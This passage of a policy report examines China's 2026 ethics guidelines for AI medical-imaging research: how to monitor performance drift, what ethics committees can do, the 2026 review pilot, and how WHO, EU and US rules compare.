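Doctors would quickly notice the first failure, because they would have almost 500 more flags to check. The second is more dangerous, with five times as many missed cancers, yet there are only 20 fewer flags among 10,000 scans. If p is the share of people with cancer:

share flagged = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

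If 1% of scans show cancer (p = 1%), losing one percentage point of specificity changes the share flagged 99 times as much as losing one point of sensitivity. In most groups of 10,000 scans, chance would move the share by up to about 0.6 points, which would hide a fall of 0.2 points. Having an 80% chance of detecting that fall would require roughly 190,000 scans. Even then, the cause would be uncertain, because the share flagged would fall by about the same amount if the software still worked properly but the cancer rate dropped from 1% to 0.8%.

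Checking confirmed cancers reveals the problem much sooner. Suppose the hospital checks whether the software flagged the earlier scans of the next 20 patients with confirmed cancer, and investigates if the software missed four or more. If sensitivity has fallen to 75%, this rule catches the problem about 77% of the time. If sensitivity is still 95%, the rule causes a needless investigation less than 2% of the time. The hospital would need to screen about 2,000 people to find 20 cancers.

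When the hospital measures the software's sensitivity, it must include cancers that doctors found later or by other means. If it counts only cancers the software flagged, sensitivity will always appear to be 100%. The hospital must also be able to match each scan to the patient's later diagnosis, which is another reason to keep coded records and not only anonymised ones.

Re-reading a random sample of unflagged scans is faster but finds few missed cancers when cancer is rare. After the fall in sensitivity, there would be 25 missed cancers among 8,935 unflagged scans, so a sample of 500 would contain one or two. Before the fall, a sample of that size would usually contain none.

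### Drift in practice

The clearest cases come from outside China. De Vries and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance in Breast Cancer Screening*, tested a commercial product on about 56,000 women from a British screening programme. After a software upgrade on the mammography machines, the share of women the AI would have recalled roughly tripled, although the AI had not changed. Setting a separate threshold for each version of the machines' software largely solved the problem.

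A case outside imaging shows the effect of a change in patients. Finlayson and colleagues (2021) report in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that in April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The pandemic had changed the mix of patients, and the tool was raising too many false alarms. Both cases involved extra alarms, the easiest kind of drift to see. Falling sensitivity may be reported less often because it is rare, or because few hospitals look for it.

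Researchers are now looking for ways to warn doctors of possible AI errors before the outcomes are known. *Automated real-time assessment of intracranial hemorrhage detection AI using an ensembled monitoring model* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) compared a commercial detector of brain bleeds with five other models on 2,919 scans. The detector's result was more trustworthy when the models agreed, and disagreement was a signal for the doctor to look again. A hospital can use this method without access to the product's inner workings, but all six models may miss the same unusual bleed.

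*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment of Clinical AI Models* (Subasri and colleagues, 2025) used Toronto hospital records to test another early-warning method on a model that predicts deaths. The method looked for changes in patient data that were likely to make the predictions worse. Retraining the model after a warning improved its predictions during the pandemic. Warnings from these methods are a good reason to investigate, but a committee still needs confirmed outcomes to know for how many patients the software is wrong.

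Before approval, the committee should ask who will collect the outcomes, how many confirmed cases each review will include, and what result will require stopping the software. An annual report that contains only the number of scans and alarms is not enough.

### When does the committee's job end?

Committees can ask for reports more often than once a year. Peking Union Medical College Hospital's 2023 training slides use intervals of three, six or 12 months, with each report due a month before the interval ends. A committee can face penalties under the 2023 medical review measures if it doesn't make researchers report or doesn't carry out follow-up reviews.

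According to the same slides, the committee's supervision begins when it approves a study and ends when it approves the study's closure. But the Subcommittee wants committees to watch for drift after a model "goes online", which may happen after the study has closed. If a team closes its study in June and the hospital starts using the software in July, the committee may no longer have a project to review.

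It is best to settle this before the study closes. The committee can ask the team to name the hospital department that will take over monitoring and to pass on the original test results for comparison. It can also require a new application if the developer will keep using patients' scans to improve the model. A hospital that buys a finished product has no study to close, so its managers need their own monitoring plan.

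### Can committees do this work?

Many ethics committees will struggle without help, although the evidence from China is mainly expert opinion, such as Liu Junrong's view that committees vary widely in ability. No national survey seems to show how many committees have an AI expert or how much time members spend on each study.

Evidence from outside China also suggests that ethics training includes little about AI, but it may not apply to large Chinese hospitals. In *Exploring the operational challenges of navigating ethical oversight*, a 2026 interview study of health research committees in Tanzania, staff described training that covered ordinary clinical trials but included little about AI. *Training Bioethics Professionals in AI Ethics* cites a 2017 review that listed 106 ethics courses, none with specific training on AI in health care. Many courses have probably changed since then.

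A committee that approves 30 AI studies a year and follows each for three years will have about 90 follow-up reviews a year on top of the 30 new applications. Software can take over some of the paperwork. Liu Yao, head of research at a university hospital in Hefei, told Zhang Fan that AI can catch most common problems in a first check, such as a mismatch between 20 participants in the study plan and 200 in the consent form. Liu wants people to keep making the decisions about risk and benefit, and said follow-up needs members' professional judgement and sometimes a site visit.

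Outside service centres are the main official way to provide expertise that a committee lacks. Under the AI measures, provinces and national departments can set up centres with full-time staff to review projects for others, train committee members and give advice. A centre can't both review and re-examine the same project. The centres should help small companies most, since few could afford a committee with experts in AI, ethics and law.

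If a hospital can't review a medical study itself, the 2023 medical review measures require it to use a regional ethics committee or the committee of a hospital of at least the same grade. An AI service centre may be neither, so it is safer for the hospital's committee to make the decision and use the centre's staff as advisers.

### The 2026 pilot

The industry ministry launched a trial of the new system in May 2026. It began in provinces that already host national AI pilot zones, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* gives the dates as 1 June to 30 November and the sites as one or two cities from each province. The cities were to set up committees and service centres, try out reviews and help turn good practice into standards. Provincial authorities were to carry out at least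 three expert re-examinations.

Three is a small number from which to learn how to interpret "highly autonomous", especially if none concerns medicine. A city could complete the pilot without reviewing any imaging studies. Xinhua names algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence as the risks behind the pilot, and the reference standards that SESEC mentions cover generative AI and AI risk in general.

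According to Red Star News, vice-minister Xin Guobin said on 26 August that several cities were carrying out reviews, but he gave no results. The trial period is over and the cities must now send the ministry summary reports, but none seemed to be public in early December. It would be most useful for hospitals to know how long reviews took, how often committees asked for changes, and whether follow-up found any problems.

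Better standards would help even committees that already have experts. At the founding meeting of the China Society for Science and Technology Ethics in late November, Jiang Xiaojuan, a professor at the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, said that ethical claims have principles but lack specific measures, so they are hard to put into practice. The new society plans to work on standards and training, according to Liu Yin. For imaging software, a good start would be a standard follow-up report form that lists the number of confirmed cases, the number the software missed, and any change of scanner or software version since the last report.

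## How do the WHO, the European Union and the United States handle the same questions?

The World Health Organization (WHO) gives researchers and ethics committees advice much like the Subcommittee's. The European Union and the United States mainly regulate products, so their rules apply to companies that sell imaging software but largely not to university teams that only publish papers. The Chinese guidelines are stricter than European and American rules about old scans and the doctor's role, but they have much less legal force.

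### The WHO's six principles

The guidelines' reference list includes the first global report on AI in health, which the WHO released in June 2021 (WHO, 2021). The report also has six principles, which the table shortens from a version by ITU (2022), the UN's telecommunications agency.

| WHO, 2021 | Guidelines, 2026 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Protect human autonomy | Respect for human agency | The Subcommittee adds that a doctor must make the final diagnosis |
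| Promote well-being, safety and the public interest | Human well-being | The Subcommittee made safety a separate principle |
| Ensure transparency and explainability | Transparency and trustworthiness | The WHO wants public debate; the Subcommittee wants a traceable history |
| Foster responsibility and accountability | No principle, but section 4.3 covers it | The Subcommittee left out redress for people harmed |
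| Ensure inclusiveness and equity | Fairness | The WHO also names sex, income and ethnicity; the Subcommittee names patients with rare diseases |
| Promote responsive and sustainable AI | No principle, but section 5.3 covers monitoring | The Subcommittee left out energy use and jobs |
| No separate principle | Privacy and data security | The WHO treats privacy as part of autonomy |
| No separate principle | Safety and control | The WHO treats safety as part of well-being |

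The two extra Chinese principles add little, because the WHO covers the same topics elsewhere. For example, the Asian Development Bank's summary lists privacy and valid consent under autonomy.

The omissions matter more. In section 4.3 of the guidelines, the Subcommittee calls for accountability but doesn't mention how patients can complain. A patient harmed by a careless reading can still sue under the Civil Code. People who think the software works worse for their group have no equally obvious way to seek redress, whereas the WHO wants redress for groups as well as individuals.

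The WHO also wants developers to publish enough information for a public debate before they design or deploy a technology. Part 6 of China's guidelines instead says researchers should help the public understand the research "correctly" (正确认识), which is useful but gives the public no say in what researchers build.

### What the WHO has published since

The Subcommittee cites only the WHO's 2021 report, though the WHO has since published more specific advice, including considerations for regulators (2023) and guidance on large multimodal models, which can work with both text and images. The WHO dates the latter to March 2025. Its *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Health* also describes a framework for training, validating and evaluating AI medical devices, which would have been useful for part 5. According to Health Policy Watch's *As Artificial Intelligence Drives Health Innovations,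 UN Agencies Launch Joint Strategic Guidelines*, the WHO and two other UN agencies have also written a guide to help innovators with patents, data and regulation.

WHO's *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (2026), a report on ethics review, is the closest match to the guidelines. It came out on 21 July, five weeks before they did. Its list of observers includes Guoyu Wang of Fudan University, apparently the Wang Guoyu who sits on the Subcommittee.

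The WHO's experts have much less confidence in ethics committees than the Subcommittee seems to. They point out that committees often review a project before anyone knows its risks, and that published AI research can become a commercial product within 12 months. They also fear that a wider mandate would overwhelm the committees. They propose sharing the work with research funders, journals, regulators and the data access committees that decide who may use a dataset.

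The Subcommittee leaves most outside checking to the ethics committee. Sharing this work among several bodies suits hospitals with weak committees better, but each body may assume that another has done the checking.

### What binds imaging software in the European Union?

The Medical Device Regulation, one of the two most relevant European laws, already applies. It puts most software that helps doctors diagnose disease into Class IIa or higher, so the maker needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks devices. The maker must also support its claims with clinical evidence and keep monitoring the product after launch.

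The second law is the AI Act of 2024, which classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs such a certificate. The maker will have to manage risks, use suitable data, keep logs and make human oversight possible. A maker that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

These duties don't apply to medical devices yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them by a year, to 2 August 2028. It also exempts products already on the market by then, unless their design changes significantly. If a company sells the first copy of a lung-nodule detector in July 2028, it can keep selling the same model to new hospitals without meeting the high-risk duties. This gives companies a reason to launch early and avoid major improvements afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by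 August 2030, but it is unclear whether every public hospital counts as a public authority.

In July 2026, the European Union kept medical devices under the AI Act but told the European Commission to specify by August 2027 which overlapping duties could be reduced, so the details could still change. *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, from the industry trade association MedTech Europe, argues that device law already covers the risks and that a separate procedure for AI would only duplicate work. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies, says a single procedure will cover both device law and the AI Act, though its members may need a new designation before they can carry it out.

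A separate proposal to revise device law, summarised by the European Parliament (2025), would go further by making the device rules the main framework for medical AI, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. The proposal is not law. Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027, according to a progress report by the Council of the European Union.

### What binds it in the United States?

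In the United States, a company generally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling imaging software. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that supports doctors' decisions, but not software that analyses medical images.

The United States has three main routes to market for medical devices. Most imaging software takes the 510(k) route, where the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. De Novo review is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk, and premarket approval is for the riskiest devices. The 510(k) route is quicker, but equivalence to an older product doesn't prove that either product helps patients.

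The most distinctive American rule lets a maker submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make the listed changes without applying again. Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* describes the plan's three parts: the planned changes, the method for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their effects.

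For example, the maker of a nodule detector might plan to retrain it on scans from a new brand of scanner. The plan could require the new version to find at least 94% of the cancers in a fresh set of 500 cases, with no more false alarms than before. In the plan, the maker would also assess whether the update might make the software worse on older scanners. Only a version that passes could go straight to hospitals. If the maker wanted the software to detect pneumonia too, it would normally have to apply again, because that is a new use.

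The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) gives the details and covers all three routes, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025). The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA as stating that its guidance creates no legally enforceable responsibilities, which is also true of the Chinese guidelines. But a company that ignores FDA guidance still has to convince the FDA, and Congress wrote the change plans themselves into law in 2022.

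### How do the rules compare?

| | Chinese guidelines | WHO | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | None alone, but ethics committees can apply them | None | Binding on products | Binding on products, though FDA guidance is not |
| Human oversight | A doctor makes the final diagnosis | People stay in control of medical decisions | From August 2028, people must be able to oversee and override the software | Depends on the use the FDA has allowed |
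| Testing across populations | Different machines, hospitals and populations | Diverse data, and openness about groups not tested | Clinical evidence now; from August 2028, data that represent the intended patients | For common types of software, enough cases from important groups |
| Changes and monitoring | The ethics committee watches for drift and problems after updates | Several bodies share continued oversight | The maker monitors the product; major changes need a new assessment | Major changes need a new application or an accepted plan; makers report serious harm |
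| Patient data without consent | Anonymised scans, if the patient signed an earlier form | A committee may waive consent under certain conditions | Depends partly on national law | Usually allowed for de-identified scans |

These columns compare different kinds of document. For products, the EU and US rules are better compared with China's device registration, which is also compulsory. For a university team that builds a model and publishes a paper, the Chinese guidelines may well be the most demanding of the four, because the AI Act exempts AI built only for scientific research and the FDA has little role in overseeing a model that nobody sells or tries on patients. India has a closer equivalent to the Chinese guidelines. Its medical research council issued ethical guidelines for health AI in 2023, with a checklist for ethics committees, according to the WHO.

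**Human oversight.** The Subcommittee wants a doctor to make every diagnosis. European law can allow software to work alone, so Vara could get a certificate for clearing normal mammograms. US requirements depend on the product. Under the federal rule, software that marks suspicious spots, such as lung nodules, is not intended to replace a radiologist's review, but the FDA has allowed IDx-DR to detect diabetic eye disease without a doctor.

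The AI Act is better on over-reliance, which the Subcommittee doesn't mention. The Act requires makers to help users stay aware of their tendency to trust the software too much, and the WHO suggests that studies examine how to prevent this.

China, the WHO, the European Union and the United States use similar wording on testing across populations, but the American rule for software that marks suspicious spots is more exact than the Chinese guidelines. It requires test data with enough cases from important groups of patients and types of image to estimate how well the software works for each. The Chinese guidelines would allow a team to report only an average.

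The WHO accepts that some models will have to be trained on limited data, for instance when a disease affects only one population. It says doctors should then use the model only for patients like those in the data, and researchers should disclose this limit.

European privacy law restricts how makers use ethnicity and other sensitive details they need to measure bias, but a new article in the AI Act lets them use these details when anonymised or synthetic data aren't enough. Makers can't pass the details on and must delete them once they have corrected the bias. The Subcommittee asks teams to measure bias but doesn't explain how they can lawfully keep the data they need.

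**Changes and monitoring.** American and European regulators can stop a major update before it reaches patients. Under China's guidelines, the ethics committee looks for problems after an update. When it first approves a study, a Chinese committee could combine the two approaches by asking for a change plan like the FDA's.

None of this ensures that the software works in a particular hospital. The WHO describes a promising approach in New Zealand, where a national group reviews proposals to use AI in the public health system. The group's laboratory can also test existing tools for accuracy and bias on local data, so the group covers everyday use, which the Chinese guidelines mostly leave out.

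### One archive under four sets of rules

The biggest practical difference is in how old scans are handled. Under China's guidelines, a hospital with ten years of chest CTs from patients who never signed a consent form must ask those patients for permission before using the scans.

Under the international guidelines quoted by the WHO, an ethics committee can waive consent if the research would be impracticable without the waiver, has important social value and poses no more than minimal risk. Patients don't need to have signed a consent form earlier.

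An American hospital can remove 18 kinds of identifier from its scans, such as names and exact dates, or have an expert confirm that the risk of identifying patients is very small. Researchers can then normally use the scans without patient consent or ethics review.

In the European Union, the rules on reusing health data now depend partly on national law. From March 2029, researchers and companies will be able to apply for access to many kinds of health data through the European Health Data Space, unless the patient has opted out. The WHO reports criticism that patients may get too little information to make a real choice, and that the system allows reuse "almost by default".

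The American approach is the easiest for researchers, but it relies heavily on de-identification, which can go wrong. The WHO describes a case in which a researcher in New Zealand removed the identifying details from a collection of chest X-rays and shared it worldwide, with an ethics committee's approval for the project. After later research linked X-rays of the same person to each other, the hosting platforms were asked to take the collection down.

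The Subcommittee's rule wouldn't prevent such matching either, since patients who sign can still be matched by the shape of their ribs. It gives patients a say before they take the risk, but it would mean losing most old archives. The WHO's conditions seem a better compromise if the hospital also limits who can use the scans.

### Does China put more stress on control?

Four of the Subcommittee's principles closely match the WHO's, so the common claim that Chinese AI ethics rules resemble Western ones in wording is largely true here. Whether the Chinese rules stress control more, as is also commonly claimed, depends on who is in control.

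The claim is right if it is about doctors' control over software, because the Subcommittee's rule on the final diagnosis is stricter than anything in European or American product law.

The evidence is mixed on whether China puts more emphasis on state control over research. Section 4.1 forbids using imaging research to "undermine social stability" (破坏社会稳定), a political condition that the WHO's principles don't include. But the guidelines give the state no new power to enforce it. European and American regulators have more legal force and more control over updates, because they can keep a product or a new version off the market. The comparison on testing across populations shows no special Chinese emphasis on control, and the rule on old scans gives patients more control, at least on paper.

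The claim is stronger for China's binding rules on research. Under the 2026 AI review measures, a team may need ethics approval even for anonymised scans, and experts chosen by the authorities also review projects on the national list. An American team with de-identified scans can usually start without either step.
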